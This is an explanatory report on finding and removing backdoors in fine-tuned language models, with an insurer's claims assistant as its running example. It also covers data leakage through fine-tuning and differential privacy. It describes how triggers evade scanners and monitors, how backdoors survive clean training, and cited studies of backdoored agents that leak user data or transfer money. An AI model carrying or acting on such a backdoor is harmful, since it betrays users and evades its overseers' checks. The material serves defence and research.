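A model can pass every check so far and still have a backdoor in its weights. No inspection can rule this out in general, as the theorems on undetectable backdoors showed for simpler networks. Practical detectors look for traces that common methods of planting backdoors tend to leave.

Microsoft described three such traces in February 2026. First, a backdoored model tends to memorise its poisoning data, and prompting it with the special markers from its chat template can make it output fragments of that data, sometimes including the trigger. Second, when a prompt contains the trigger, the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input affects the next token, handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much less random. Third, an inexact version of the trigger can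 still activate the backdoor, and in some models a single token of it is enough.

Suppose the word "quillomar" made the insurer's assistant always answer "Claim approved". The scanner would first collect text the model had memorised and look for recurring strings. It would then try each string in ordinary prompts, measure the changes in attention and randomness, and rank the likely triggers. An engineer could put the top candidates into test claims and read the answers. These steps require running the model but not training it, which reduces the computation needed.

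Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and found it effective, with a low rate of false alarms. It still recommends using the scanner as only one of several defences. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the method offers no formal guarantee. The scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context if the attacker has trained the model not to react to near-misses.

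The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft had more difficulty with triggers that produce varied output, such as insecure code, so a backdoor that produces random gibberish would probably be hard to find too. Some backdoored models may also leak little of their poisoning data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoning data (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026).

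Haselhorst and colleagues propose a detector that does not need leaked data. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts almost certainly lack the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor. They then run both models on 518 groups of other prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models' activations differ. Groups close to the trigger should rank highest.

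The researchers scored the top ten places on a scale where a perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one averages about 0.01. The score was 0.74 for a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter and 0.34 for one triggered by a fixed string. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. An insurer whose test prompts were unrelated to the trigger would get lower scores.

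Other detectors monitor the model while it runs. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's activations without showing it the trigger. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the classifier achieved an AUROC above 99%, meaning that it had over a 99% chance of scoring a random triggered input higher than a random ordinary one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the signal may be absent in other model families, or in a backdoor trained to evade the classifier.

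### Why one monitor flagged nearly everything

*Watch the Weights* describes a monitor that starts from what fine-tuning changed. Zhong and Raghunathan take two matrices from each layer of the suspect model and subtract the corresponding matrices of the base model:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base) = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

The sum on the right, called a singular value decomposition, splits the change into separate directions uᵢ, and σᵢ is the size of the change along each. The researchers keep the 20 largest directions per matrix, or 40 per layer. They calibrate the monitor by running ordinary conversations through the model and recording how closely its activations align with each direction. The lowest and highest values for each direction set its normal range, and an input that falls outside any of these ranges raises an alarm.

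In eight of nine set-ups, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the responses to prompts with a trigger, and false alarms stayed below 1%. In the ninth it flagged only 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the calibration conversations, so the monitor had learned to treat them as normal.

Boisvert and colleagues got very different results when they tested the monitor on their backdoored agents. It flagged every attack, but also 97% of harmless airline-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks. At those rates, an insurer processing 1,000 claims a day would get at least 970 false alarms, and an alarm would be almost useless for telling whether a claim contained a trigger.

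The reason lies in the calibration data. Suppose the monitor has seen n − 1 inputs and the next one is of the same kind. It has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about

2t / n

For a model with 28 layers, t is 40 × 28 = 1,120. The limit is about 22% after 10,000 calibration inputs, but after only 1,000 it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. The actual rate can be much lower, because one odd input often breaks several records at once. The limit no longer holds if the new inputs are of a different kind from the calibration data.

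For the airline test, Boisvert and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 1,000 samples of their clean training data. At most 7% of that data came from airline tasks and the rest were general tool-use examples, so normal airline conversations looked abnormal. For the web test, they used 10,000 recordings from the same simulated websites, but another project had collected them, and every harmless task still set off an alarm. Zhong and Raghunathan had calibrated on a broad mix of real and synthetic chats. The mix contained no exam questions, but these rarely caused false alarms in their tests, probably because the mix was varied enough to cover them.

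The insurer is in a better position than Boisvert and colleagues because it has 20,000 real claims. It could calibrate on most of them and use the rest to measure the false alarm rate. But if somebody had planted the trigger in those claims, calibration would train the monitor to ignore it, as may have happened with "2024".

The monitor also needs the weights from before the suspect fine-tuning. It can compare a third party's fine-tuned version of Llama with Meta's original, but it cannot find a backdoor that was already in the original. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried using only one model's weights, without comparing them to an earlier version. This worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others.

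For the claims assistant, downloading the original developer's release is cheaper than scanning a stranger's version and avoids the risk that the stranger added a backdoor. Scanning that release with a method like Microsoft's is still worthwhile if the insurer has an engineer who can run it. If the scan finds a working trigger, the insurer should discard the model, because the method detects backdoors but does not repair them (AI News, *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*). If the scan finds nothing, the insurer should repeat it after fine-tuning. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites an attack triggered by fine-tuning itself, so a model could behave normally in every test until the insurer trains it on its own claims.

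## What re-training on private data removes from a public model

Fine-tuning a public model on clean private records often weakens a backdoor in its weights but does not reliably remove it. In experiments published in 2025 and 2026, the attack success rate after clean training ranged from 0% to 100%. An insurer that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its 20,000 claims will probably get a better claims assistant, but it can't tell from the training alone whether the assistant has a backdoor.

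This applies only to behaviour the model has learned, not to hostile code or to backdoors in the architecture.

### Four forms of re-training

Re-training can take four forms, which differ in how far they can move the weights.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight slightly after each batch of records. With 16 records in a batch, three passes over the insurer's records take 3,750 updates.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) builds its small set of added weights from two thin matrices, B and A, for each weight matrix W that it adapts. The model then uses

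W + BA

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, LoRA trains only 131,072 numbers for that matrix, or 0.8% as many. Adding the product BA can still change every entry of W, but only in combinations of 16 patterns. Any backdoor in W remains in the original weights, and removing BA restores exactly the model the insurer downloaded.

Continued pre-training trains the model to predict the next token of raw text, as its developer did, but on an organisation's own documents. It can change the weights more than a short fine-tuning run, mainly because it involves more updates. A company with a billion tokens of internal documents could train an 8-billion-parameter model on them once in about 33 GPU-hours. The insurer has only a fiftieth as much text.

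In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Training can update all of the model's weights or use LoRA. It rewards only what the scorer measures, and it has no direct effect on behaviour that never appears in the attempts.

How much re-training changes a model depends on the size of each update as well as the method. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried to teach a model seven new behaviours by full fine-tuning. The model learned none of them at a learning rate (which sets the size of each update) of 0.000001, but learned them reliably at about 0.00001. Much higher rates could ruin a model, as in six of their LoRA runs, which left it able to complete at most 8% of ordinary tasks. A supplier that says only that it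 "fine-tuned the model on clean data" may therefore have barely changed it.

### Why clean examples can leave a backdoor in place

Suppose the downloaded model produces gibberish whenever a claim contains the word "quillomar", which appears in none of the insurer's records. For each record, the training program computes a loss, which is low if the model gives a high probability to the claims handler's summary. Training does not directly penalise the gibberish, because none of the 20,000 records triggers it. A backdoored model and a clean one can therefore have the same loss on every record.

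The backdoor can still fade as a side effect, because many of the weights that produce it also help to process ordinary claims. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate the effect of one small update as

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η (g_b · g_c)

The backdoor loss is low when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's response. The gradient g_c shows how the loss on clean records changes as each weight changes, g_b shows the same for the backdoor loss, and η is the learning rate. The product of the two gradients depends on their lengths and the angle φ between them:

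g_b · g_c = ‖g_b‖ ‖g_c‖ cos φ

The cosine of this angle, called the cosine similarity, is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the cosine is negative, an update that improves the summaries also makes the attacker's response less likely, so the backdoor fades. If it is near zero, the update hardly affects the backdoor, and if it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor.

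Zhan and colleagues tested this on three coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. For ordinary backdoors, the clean gradient pointed partly against the backdoor in all three models, and clean training removed most of the attack's success. For backdoors they had refined to persist, the gradient pointed very slightly towards the backdoor, and more of them survived. Backdoors that the model had learned more firmly also survived better. Among versions of one model with similar gradient alignment, the weakest backdoors worked 23% of the time after clean training and the strongest up to 95%.

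*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two backdoors in a model with half a billion parameters. Each made the model refuse to answer when its trigger followed a film review. The ordinary backdoor had a cosine similarity of 0.20, and fine-tuning on clean reviews cut its attack success rate from 100% to 70%. The backdoor designed to last had a cosine similarity of 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100% after the same fine-tuning.

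These two results fit the theory only loosely. According to the formula, a cosine of 0.20 should have strengthened the ordinary backdoor slightly, but Cui and colleagues measured the gradients at the model's last layer rather than across all its weights, and the angle can change during training. Two backdoors in one small model are also too few to establish how high the cosine must be for a backdoor to last. The insurer could not measure the cosine anyway, because calculating g_b requires examples with the trigger. If it had those examples, it could train the model to answer them normally.

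A backdoor may also survive because it is in a part of the model that fine-tuning barely changes. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes such backdoors in models that control robots. After clean fine-tuning, they still worked 95.3% and 91.7% of the time in two simulated settings and 79.8% on real robots. Backdoors from an earlier method that did not target such parts worked only 31.7% to 39.4% of the time.

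Engineers usually try to preserve a model's existing skills during fine-tuning, and this can preserve a backdoor too. Cui and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a long-lasting backdoor and trained it on mathematics and programming. Full fine-tuning on these new tasks alone reduced the attack success rate to 67%, but accuracy on film reviews also fell, to 81%. Mixing clean film reviews into the training raised accuracy to 88% but returned the attack success rate to 100%. Freezing some of the weights kept accuracy at 95% and the attack success rate at 100%, but the model solved only 9.8% of the programming problems, compared with about 46% without freezing.

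### How much of a backdoor survives

A trigger can be the length of the input rather than a word. In *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), a model revealed its confidential system prompt once a request passed about 64 tokens. The attack worked on up to 100% of requests just above that length, and still worked about 40% of the time after the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic.

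The table compares this result with others. Except where it says otherwise, the clean training was fine-tuning on example answers.

| Source | Model and backdoor | Clean training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters, ordinary backdoor | One round on film reviews | 100% to 70% |
| Cui and colleagues | Same model, backdoor designed to last | One round on film reviews | 100% to 100% |
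| Cui and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion, ordinary backdoor | One round on film reviews | 87% to 4% |
| Wen and colleagues | Open-weight language model, length trigger | One round on news articles | Up to 100%, then about 40% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 agents that leak user data | Thousands of tool-use or web-browsing examples | Stayed above 90% with tools and at 100% on the web |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion, shop agent | Reinforcement learning, three passes over 200 tasks | 99.7% to 99.6% |
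| Zhan and colleagues | Coding agents of 3, 7 and 30 billion, ordinary backdoor | 3,000 updates on coding examples | 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% |
| Zhan and colleagues | The same agents after those updates | 150 steps of reinforcement learning | 8%, 20% and 7% to 7%, 20% and 8% |
| Zhan and colleagues | The same three models, backdoor refined to last | 3,000 updates on coding examples | 21%, 74% and 37% afterwards |

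The results of Boisvert and colleagues look the most discouraging, partly because the models they started from were heavily poisoned. Half of the training data was poisoned for the tool-using agent, and a quarter for the web agent. An outsider who slipped a few documents into a developer's dataset could not poison that much of it, but a stranger who publishes a fine-tuned model could, because they choose all of its training data. In the web test, the clean training used the same dataset minus the poisoned examples, which should have given it a good chance of overwriting the backdoor.

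Zhan and colleagues give the best evidence for clean training. They used 3,000 updates, close to the insurer's 3,750, and cut the attack success rate of every ordinary backdoor by at least 80 percentage points. More clean training on the 7-billion-parameter model reduced the remaining success rate but did not eliminate it.

A low rate can still be dangerous if the attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose a backdoor works on 7% of claims that contain the trigger, and each attempt is independent. A fraudster who submits ten such claims has a 52% chance that at least one succeeds:

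1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

With 32 claims, the chance rises to 90%. The insurer would need to notice the pattern early, which is hard if the claims come from different accounts.

Reinforcement learning removed very little of what was left. Boisvert and colleagues rewarded their shop agent only for completing tasks, and the trigger never appeared in training. The agent's success on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack continued to work almost every time. Even if a trigger had appeared, the agent could have leaked the customer's data, finished the task and received the full reward. In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate doubled during reinforcement learning, from 6% to 12%, but the test used only 100 inputs, so the increase could be due to chance.

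Fine-tuning can even make a backdoor usable. In the poisoning experiments by Hu and colleagues, the attack rarely worked straight after pre-training because the models had not yet learned the format of a conversation. After clean fine-tuning taught them the format, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of test prompts. The rate stayed above 91% through further training on human preferences and with reinforcement learning. An insurer that tested a base model before turning it into an assistant could miss a backdoor like this.

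Whether a backdoor survives further training can depend on details that nobody downstream can see, such as which AI model wrote the examples used to teach it. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived further training with success rates of 54% to 77%, and taught the same triggers and actions again using example conversations written by a different AI model. The new versions worked as well as the originals at first, but four of the five disappeared under the same further training. Five cases are too few for a general rule, but they show why the insurer can't predict survival from the type of trigger alone.

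Whether re-training removes a backdoor also depends on how the attacker planted it. Cui and colleagues tested a backdoor written directly into the weights, without poisoned training data. Before fine-tuning, it worked only about half to two-thirds of the time, but clean fine-tuning did not reduce that rate at all in two of three models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that attacks of this kind have less effect on newer open-weight models, so the insurer may be less likely to meet a working one.

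### When clean data strengthens the poison

In all these experiments, the clean training came after the poisoning. If the insurer adds a vendor's 10,000 summaries to its own records, clean and poisoned examples could be mixed in the same training run, and the clean ones may even strengthen the poison's effect.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed an AI model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German. A copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users answered 72.0% of prompts from "Michael" in German, and none from anyone else. Longer training did not explain the difference, because the same number of updates on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone still produced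 no German.

Their explanation is that in the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always appear together. Training can link German to the task, in which case the model won't use it in an ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In a simple statistical model, the share of the hidden trait that appears in conversations with the trigger is

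L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent resistance to linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task gives 0.76.

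A similar but smaller effect occurred with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on tests, with a system prompt that asked only for a passing score. Under that prompt, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, up from 4.3% before training. The rate was 15.7% when only 20% of the training examples showed cheating and the rest were normal answers under a normal prompt.

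Not all clean data has this effect. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers reduced the rate to zero, while replacing half of them only lowered it. The language-model experiments used two small models and mostly LoRA. In most runs of the German test with full fine-tuning, the model learned the behaviour and then lost it in later passes. Clarke and colleagues did not test clean data applied after a model had learned a backdoor, so their results are not evidence that fine-tuning a downloaded model on private claims will make its backdoors worse.

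The main lesson for the insurer is to test a model fine-tuned on the actual mixture of the vendor's summaries and its own 20,000 records, which have the same task and format. A model fine-tuned on the summaries alone may show nothing odd even if they are harmful in combination with the insurer's records. The insurer could also remove anything that identifies the vendor's summaries, such as a special header, before mixing them with its own records. Clarke and colleagues suggest this kind of standardisation but have not tested it.

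### Overwriting an unknown backdoor with a known one

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender chooses a new trigger and response, fine-tunes the model until this new backdoor works, and then fine-tunes it again on examples that contain the new trigger but show normal behaviour. The defender hopes that unlearning the new backdoor will also break the unknown one.

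Huang and colleagues ran this procedure on Qwen3-8B, set up as an agent that can manage files, send email and transfer money. In 15 of their 115 runs the new backdoor did not take hold. In the other 100, installing it had these effects on the original:

| Outcome for the original backdoor | Runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Trigger still had an effect, but no longer caused the original attack | 19 |
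| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 runs in the second row, the old trigger usually set off the new backdoor's action instead, so real defenders would choose a harmless action for the new backdoor. In these simulations, however, the new actions came from the same list as the original attacks, which included deleting files and sending money.

The unlearning round removed most of the remaining attacks. When its examples showed the agent doing the user's task as normal, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. When they showed the agent announcing the trigger and declining to act on it, the backdoor fell below the same threshold in 14 of 18 runs. These runs included a larger share of the less persistent backdoors than the full experiment did, which probably makes these results look better than they otherwise would. The known backdoor stopped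 working entirely in 37 of 40 runs and worked 1% or 2% of the time in the other three.

Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors in one model. When a model had two to four, installing a new one erased the existing backdoors in only 28 of 78 cases (36%). Unlearning the new one afterwards still cleared the originals in 19 of 21 cases. When the defender already knew one of the original triggers and trained the model to ignore it, the other backdoors succeeded less than 5% of the time in 52 of 60 tests.

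These results are encouraging for a defender who doesn't know what to look for, but they come from one 8-billion-parameter model and one family of simulated tasks. The tests were also small, with as few as 16 tasks in the banking setting. Even if an attack fails in all 26 tasks of a test, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 11%. The main results also don't separate the effect of the known backdoor from that of further training in general. Zhan and colleagues removed most of an ordinary backdoor's success by fine-tuning on clean examples alone, so ordinary fine-tuning might have erased some of these backdoors too.

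Unlearning with normal task examples had modest side effects, reducing success on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points in a model that had previously completed only 50% to 69% of them. The researchers still found traces of the old trigger in the internal state of one treated model, although it now behaved normally. Nobody knows whether later training could turn such traces back into a working attack.

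An insurer with a machine-learning engineer could try this on a model it has a strong reason to keep rather than replace.

### Pruning, merging and distillation

Pruning removes weights or whole units that contribute little on clean inputs, because a backdoor may use units that are inactive unless the trigger is present. The defender runs ordinary claims through the model, removes the least active units, and usually fine-tunes what remains to repair the damage. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that pruning or fine-tuning alone may not stop a sophisticated backdoor, but that using both can weaken or remove some backdoors.

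An attacker can defeat pruning by making the backdoor use the same units that the model uses for ordinary work. Pruning can also remove useful skills that the model rarely needs. Units that are inactive on 5,000 routine windscreen claims may be the ones the model needs for a claim about a car damaged by a horse. If the insurer prunes a model, it should measure performance on unusual claims separately, because an average over all claims could hide the loss.

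Merging combines the weights of two models with the same architecture, normally two descendants of the same base model:

W(merged) = (1 − α) W(suspect) + α W(clean)

With α = 0.5, the merged model keeps half of each weight difference between the suspect and clean models. This may weaken a backdoor that exists only in the suspect model, but it weakens that model's useful new skills in the same way. Halving a change in the weights does not necessarily halve the attack success rate. One published method, fine-mixing, combines the suspect weights with clean ones and then fine-tunes the result.

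Merging two models won't remove a backdoor that both inherited from their common ancestor. If the insurer has a clean relative of the suspect model, it could usually fine-tune that one on its own records and discard the suspect model. Merging makes sense mainly when the suspect model has a valuable skill that the insurer can't afford to train into the clean one.

Distillation trains a clean student model on the suspect model's answers to ordinary prompts. Since the prompts don't contain the trigger, the answers should include few examples of the attacker's response. The student also starts from different weights, so it does not directly inherit the suspect model's. The insurer might use a large suspect model to summarise its 20,000 claims, then check the summaries and fine-tune a smaller trusted model on them.

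The student will often be worse than its teacher, especially on kinds of claim the prompts did not cover. It can also pick up the teacher's hidden traits, which included backdoors in experiments cited by Clarke and colleagues. They also warn that if a student learns from several specialised teachers, a bad trait from one might appear only in that teacher's subject, where a general test could miss it.

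None of these methods is a general remedy. When Li and colleagues tested defences from one stage of a model's life against attacks from another, the defences rarely worked on attacks they were not designed for. Success also depended on the model's architecture and its earlier safety training.

### What the insurer can claim afterwards

After fine-tuning, the insurer will test the assistant on claims it held back from training. A high score shows that the assistant handles similar claims well, but it is almost no evidence about a backdoor whose trigger is not in the test. If a clean model and a backdoored one are equally likely to score 92%, a score of 92% does not change the odds of a backdoor.

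A compromised model can score about as well as a clean one. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model for news articles, and it scored 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor. It still output its system prompt in about 40% of tests that included the trigger. After pre-training, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

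Ordinary tests can expose a clumsy backdoor. After Zhan and colleagues planted one in their 30-billion-parameter model, it solved 20 of 300 software problems, down from 101. A buyer who compared the model with the original developer's published scores would have noticed the drop. A test can also set off a backdoor by accident if the trigger is common. The insurer should include very short and very long claims in its tests, because length can be a trigger.

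The insurer can test how well its own fine-tuning removes a simple backdoor by planting a harmless one in a copy of the model. An engineer trains the copy to answer with a fixed nonsense sentence when a claim contains an invented word, and measures how often this works. The engineer then runs the planned fine-tuning on the copy, measures again to see how much of the backdoor survived, and deletes the copy. This should take a few GPU-hours, but the test will overestimate how well fine-tuning removes a real attacker's backdoor if the attacker designed it to last.

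| Statement about the fine-tuned assistant | Can the insurer make it? |
|---|---|
| "It summarises 92% of our test claims correctly." | Yes, for claims similar to those in the test |
| "The same training cut our own test backdoor from 98% to 10%." | Yes, but only about that backdoor and that training run |
| "If the model had an ordinary backdoor, fine-tuning has probably weakened it." | Yes, as a judgement, if full fine-tuning changed the model substantially |
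| "We found no backdoor." | Yes, if it also says which triggers and detection methods it tried |
| "Our training data was clean, so the model is clean." | No, because the backdoor may have been in the weights already |
| "Reinforcement learning removed anything that was left." | No, because backdoors survived it almost unchanged |
| "Fine-tuning on private data makes a public model safe." | No |

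If a regulator or customer asks where the assistant came from, the insurer should still name the original public model and its exact revision. If someone later discovers a backdoor in that revision, the insurer should assume that its fine-tuned version also has it until a test with the actual trigger shows otherwise.

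## What re-training on private data can expose or weaken

Fine-tuning stores traces of the insurer's claims in a model that other people will query, and someone may be able to extract parts of those claims. It can also undo some of the public model's safety training. Because the fine-tuned model still resembles the public one, attacks developed on the public model often work on it too. All of this can happen even if nobody has tampered with the public model or the training records.

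### How a model gives up its training data

A model has memorised a record if training makes it predict the record's exact text much better than similar text it wasn't trained on. Extraction means getting the model to output that text, usually by giving it the words that came before. Membership inference means testing whether a particular record was in the training set, for example by checking whether the model's loss on it is unusually low. The attacker must already have the record and learns only that the model was trained on it. That can still do harm. If the insurer trained a model only on suspected frauds, finding someone's claim in the training set would reveal that the insurer suspected them.

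Private data is much easier to extract from a model when it is repeated in the training data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning dataset, in records that appeared between one and 50 times. They trained four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on it for three passes, then prompted each model with the text before a planted value. Llama 3.2 reproduced 16.4% of the values that appeared five times, 64.4% of those that appeared ten times and 94.7% of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma 3 reproduced almost none at ten times but 61.7% at 50. In a separate check that used the same 50 values at every frequency, Gemma 2 reproduced none when they appeared once and 98% when they appeared 50 times.

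One of the four models, VaultGemma, had a formal privacy guarantee for its original training data. It still leaked 45.8% of the values that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data, because the guarantee does not cover later training.

A membership test is a poor substitute for trying to extract the data. One such test distinguished training records from others almost perfectly in some set-ups, but Noor and colleagues found that it was barely better than guessing at predicting which planted values could be extracted. The insurer can't assume that a record with a low membership score is safe from extraction.

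The planted values were also the answers that the models learned to give, whereas policyholders' details would more often be in the claim that the insurer's assistant reads. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied this second situation in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, using synthetic financial texts and German hospital records. In their strongest test, they gave a model the text before a patient's name, plus its first letter. A 1-billion-parameter model completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning on about 26,000 discharge summaries and 91 afterwards, though both totals covered only 15 different names. The average over several training runs was about 46. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the count fell from 83 to 48.

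The models had not seen these private records before fine-tuning, so their earlier completions were presumably guesses. A leak test therefore needs to include the original model for comparison. Repetition was a poor predictor here, explaining less than 24% of the variation in how often the models produced a name. Many of the most frequent names were in document headers, which were irrelevant to the task. Repetition may matter most when the task requires the model to produce the repeated text.

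### Base models prepared to steal data

The developers of these models had not tampered with them. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that a dishonest developer can prepare a base model so that it later reveals the data a customer fine-tuned it on. The developer only needs to send requests to the fine-tuned model and read its answers, without access to the customer's weights or computers.

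The researchers prepared four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on 5,000 examples of general or financial questions and answers. In realistic conditions they recovered up to 76.3% of the questions word for word. When they knew the first word of every question and how many questions began with it, the figure reached 94.9%. Preparing the models did not lower their scores on general tests. The researchers recovered only the questions, but in the insurer's data each "question" is a claim containing the policyholder's details.

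The attack needs the customer to train the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, which several popular training programs do by default. When the researchers trained the model to predict only the answers, their measure of overlap with real questions fell from 63.5 to 14.3 out of 100. An unprepared model trained in the default way scored 27.4. The insurer should already be training its model to predict only the summaries its staff wrote, to guard against poisoned claims. Leaving out the rest of the text costs nothing, but it isn't an option in continued pre-training on raw documents, where the model has to predict all the text.

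Using LoRA as a precaution made little difference to the leakage, and more passes over the data increased it. Asking models to repeat their training data identified some prepared models, but failed to identify a model that responded only to a meaningless code phrase.

Hostile code can steal data even when the computer has no network connection. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the attacker supplied the program files that came with a model. During fine-tuning, this code found secrets such as access keys and made the model memorise them. The attacker later retrieved the secrets by querying the fine-tuned model, so the code never had to send anything out.

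The researchers planted artificial secrets in three datasets, about as densely as sensitive details occur in a collection of real emails. They recovered at least 98% of the secrets exactly from a 3-billion-parameter model, while the model's performance on its ordinary task fell by at most 3%. When they roughly doubled the density, the recovery rate fell to 67%. Four code scanners raised no alerts, and AI models failed to identify the theft in 30 reviews.

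The insurer can avoid this attack by refusing code that comes with a model, as it already should for safe loading. This rules out some popular models, since Li, Zhou and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face required users to run such code. Isolating the training machine still helps because it stops malware from sending files out immediately, but it can't stop data stored in the weights from leaving when the insurer puts the model into service.

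### Removing identifiers and repeated records

The insurer can replace names, addresses, phone numbers and policy numbers with labels such as "CUSTOMER_1", keeping each label the same throughout a claim so that the model can still track who did what. It should do this in the summaries as well as the claims, because the model learns to write the summaries.

Automatic tools will miss some identifiers. If each of the 20,000 records contained five identifiers and a tool caught 99% of them, 1,000 would remain. Li, Zhou and colleagues report that Canadian regulators found that conversations OpenAI had used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still contained sensitive information after filtering and human review. A person should check a random sample of the cleaned records and improve the rules if the tool has missed a whole type of identifier.

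Removing names does not make a claim anonymous. If a horse damaged a car in a small village, neighbours may recognise the owner from the claim. Changing the animal or leaving out the village would protect the owner better, but each change makes the training data a little less like the claims the assistant will handle.

Deleting duplicate records takes little effort, and the experiments with planted phone numbers suggest it can prevent much of the leakage. But ordinary duplicate removal won't protect a policyholder who has made ten different claims, because only the personal details repeat, not the whole record. The insurer should search for identifiers that still appear in more than a few records and remove those first.

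### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let M be the training procedure, including its random choices, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails. Suppose a model trained without a particular claim has a 0.1% chance of revealing a phone number. With ε = 5, adding the claim can multiply that chance by at most e⁵, or about 148, which raises it to about 15%. That is a weak guarantee, although real attacks often achieve much less than the limit allows.

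The usual method, DP-SGD, changes each training update in two ways. It first computes a separate gradient gᵢ for every record in the batch and shortens any that is longer than a limit C:

gᵢ′ = gᵢ · min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖)

Clipping shrinks any gradient longer than C to length C. If C is 1 and an unusual claim produces a gradient of length 8, clipping divides it by 8. The method then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C. Clipping limits how far any one record can move the weights, and the noise hides the small effect that remains. A smaller ε requires more noise.

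Clipping alone gives no guarantee. Noor and colleagues found that it cut extraction from Llama at ten copies from 64.4% to almost nothing, but at 50 copies they extracted every planted value. For Gemma 3 at 50 copies, clipping raised extraction from 61.7% to 83.3%. When they combined clipping with noise, at ε = 5, they extracted none of the planted values in 9,600 tests across the four models.

That result is better than the theory guarantees. The guarantee covers one record, and if the same person appears in k records, the effective ε is k times as large. For 50 copies it would be 250, which is so large that the guarantee rules out almost nothing. A policyholder with ten claims would have an effective ε of 50. To give each customer the stated protection, the insurer would have to treat all of a customer's claims as one record when it clips the gradients.

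The accuracy cost varies greatly. All the scores below are out of 100.

| Source | Task and model | ε | Ordinary training | With differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor and colleagues | Sorting news by topic, Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 5 | 89.9 | 77.8 |
| Noor and colleagues | Judging whether one sentence follows from another, same model | 5 | 78.8 | 47.4 |
| Noor and colleagues | Same task, Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5 | 86.5 | 73.8 |
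| Szep and colleagues | Classifying financial texts, Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 6 | 87.2 | 74.8 |
| Szep and colleagues | Same task and model | 2 | 87.2 | 66.2 |
| Szep and colleagues | Extracting facts from pathology reports, same model | 6 | 86.2 | 55.1 |
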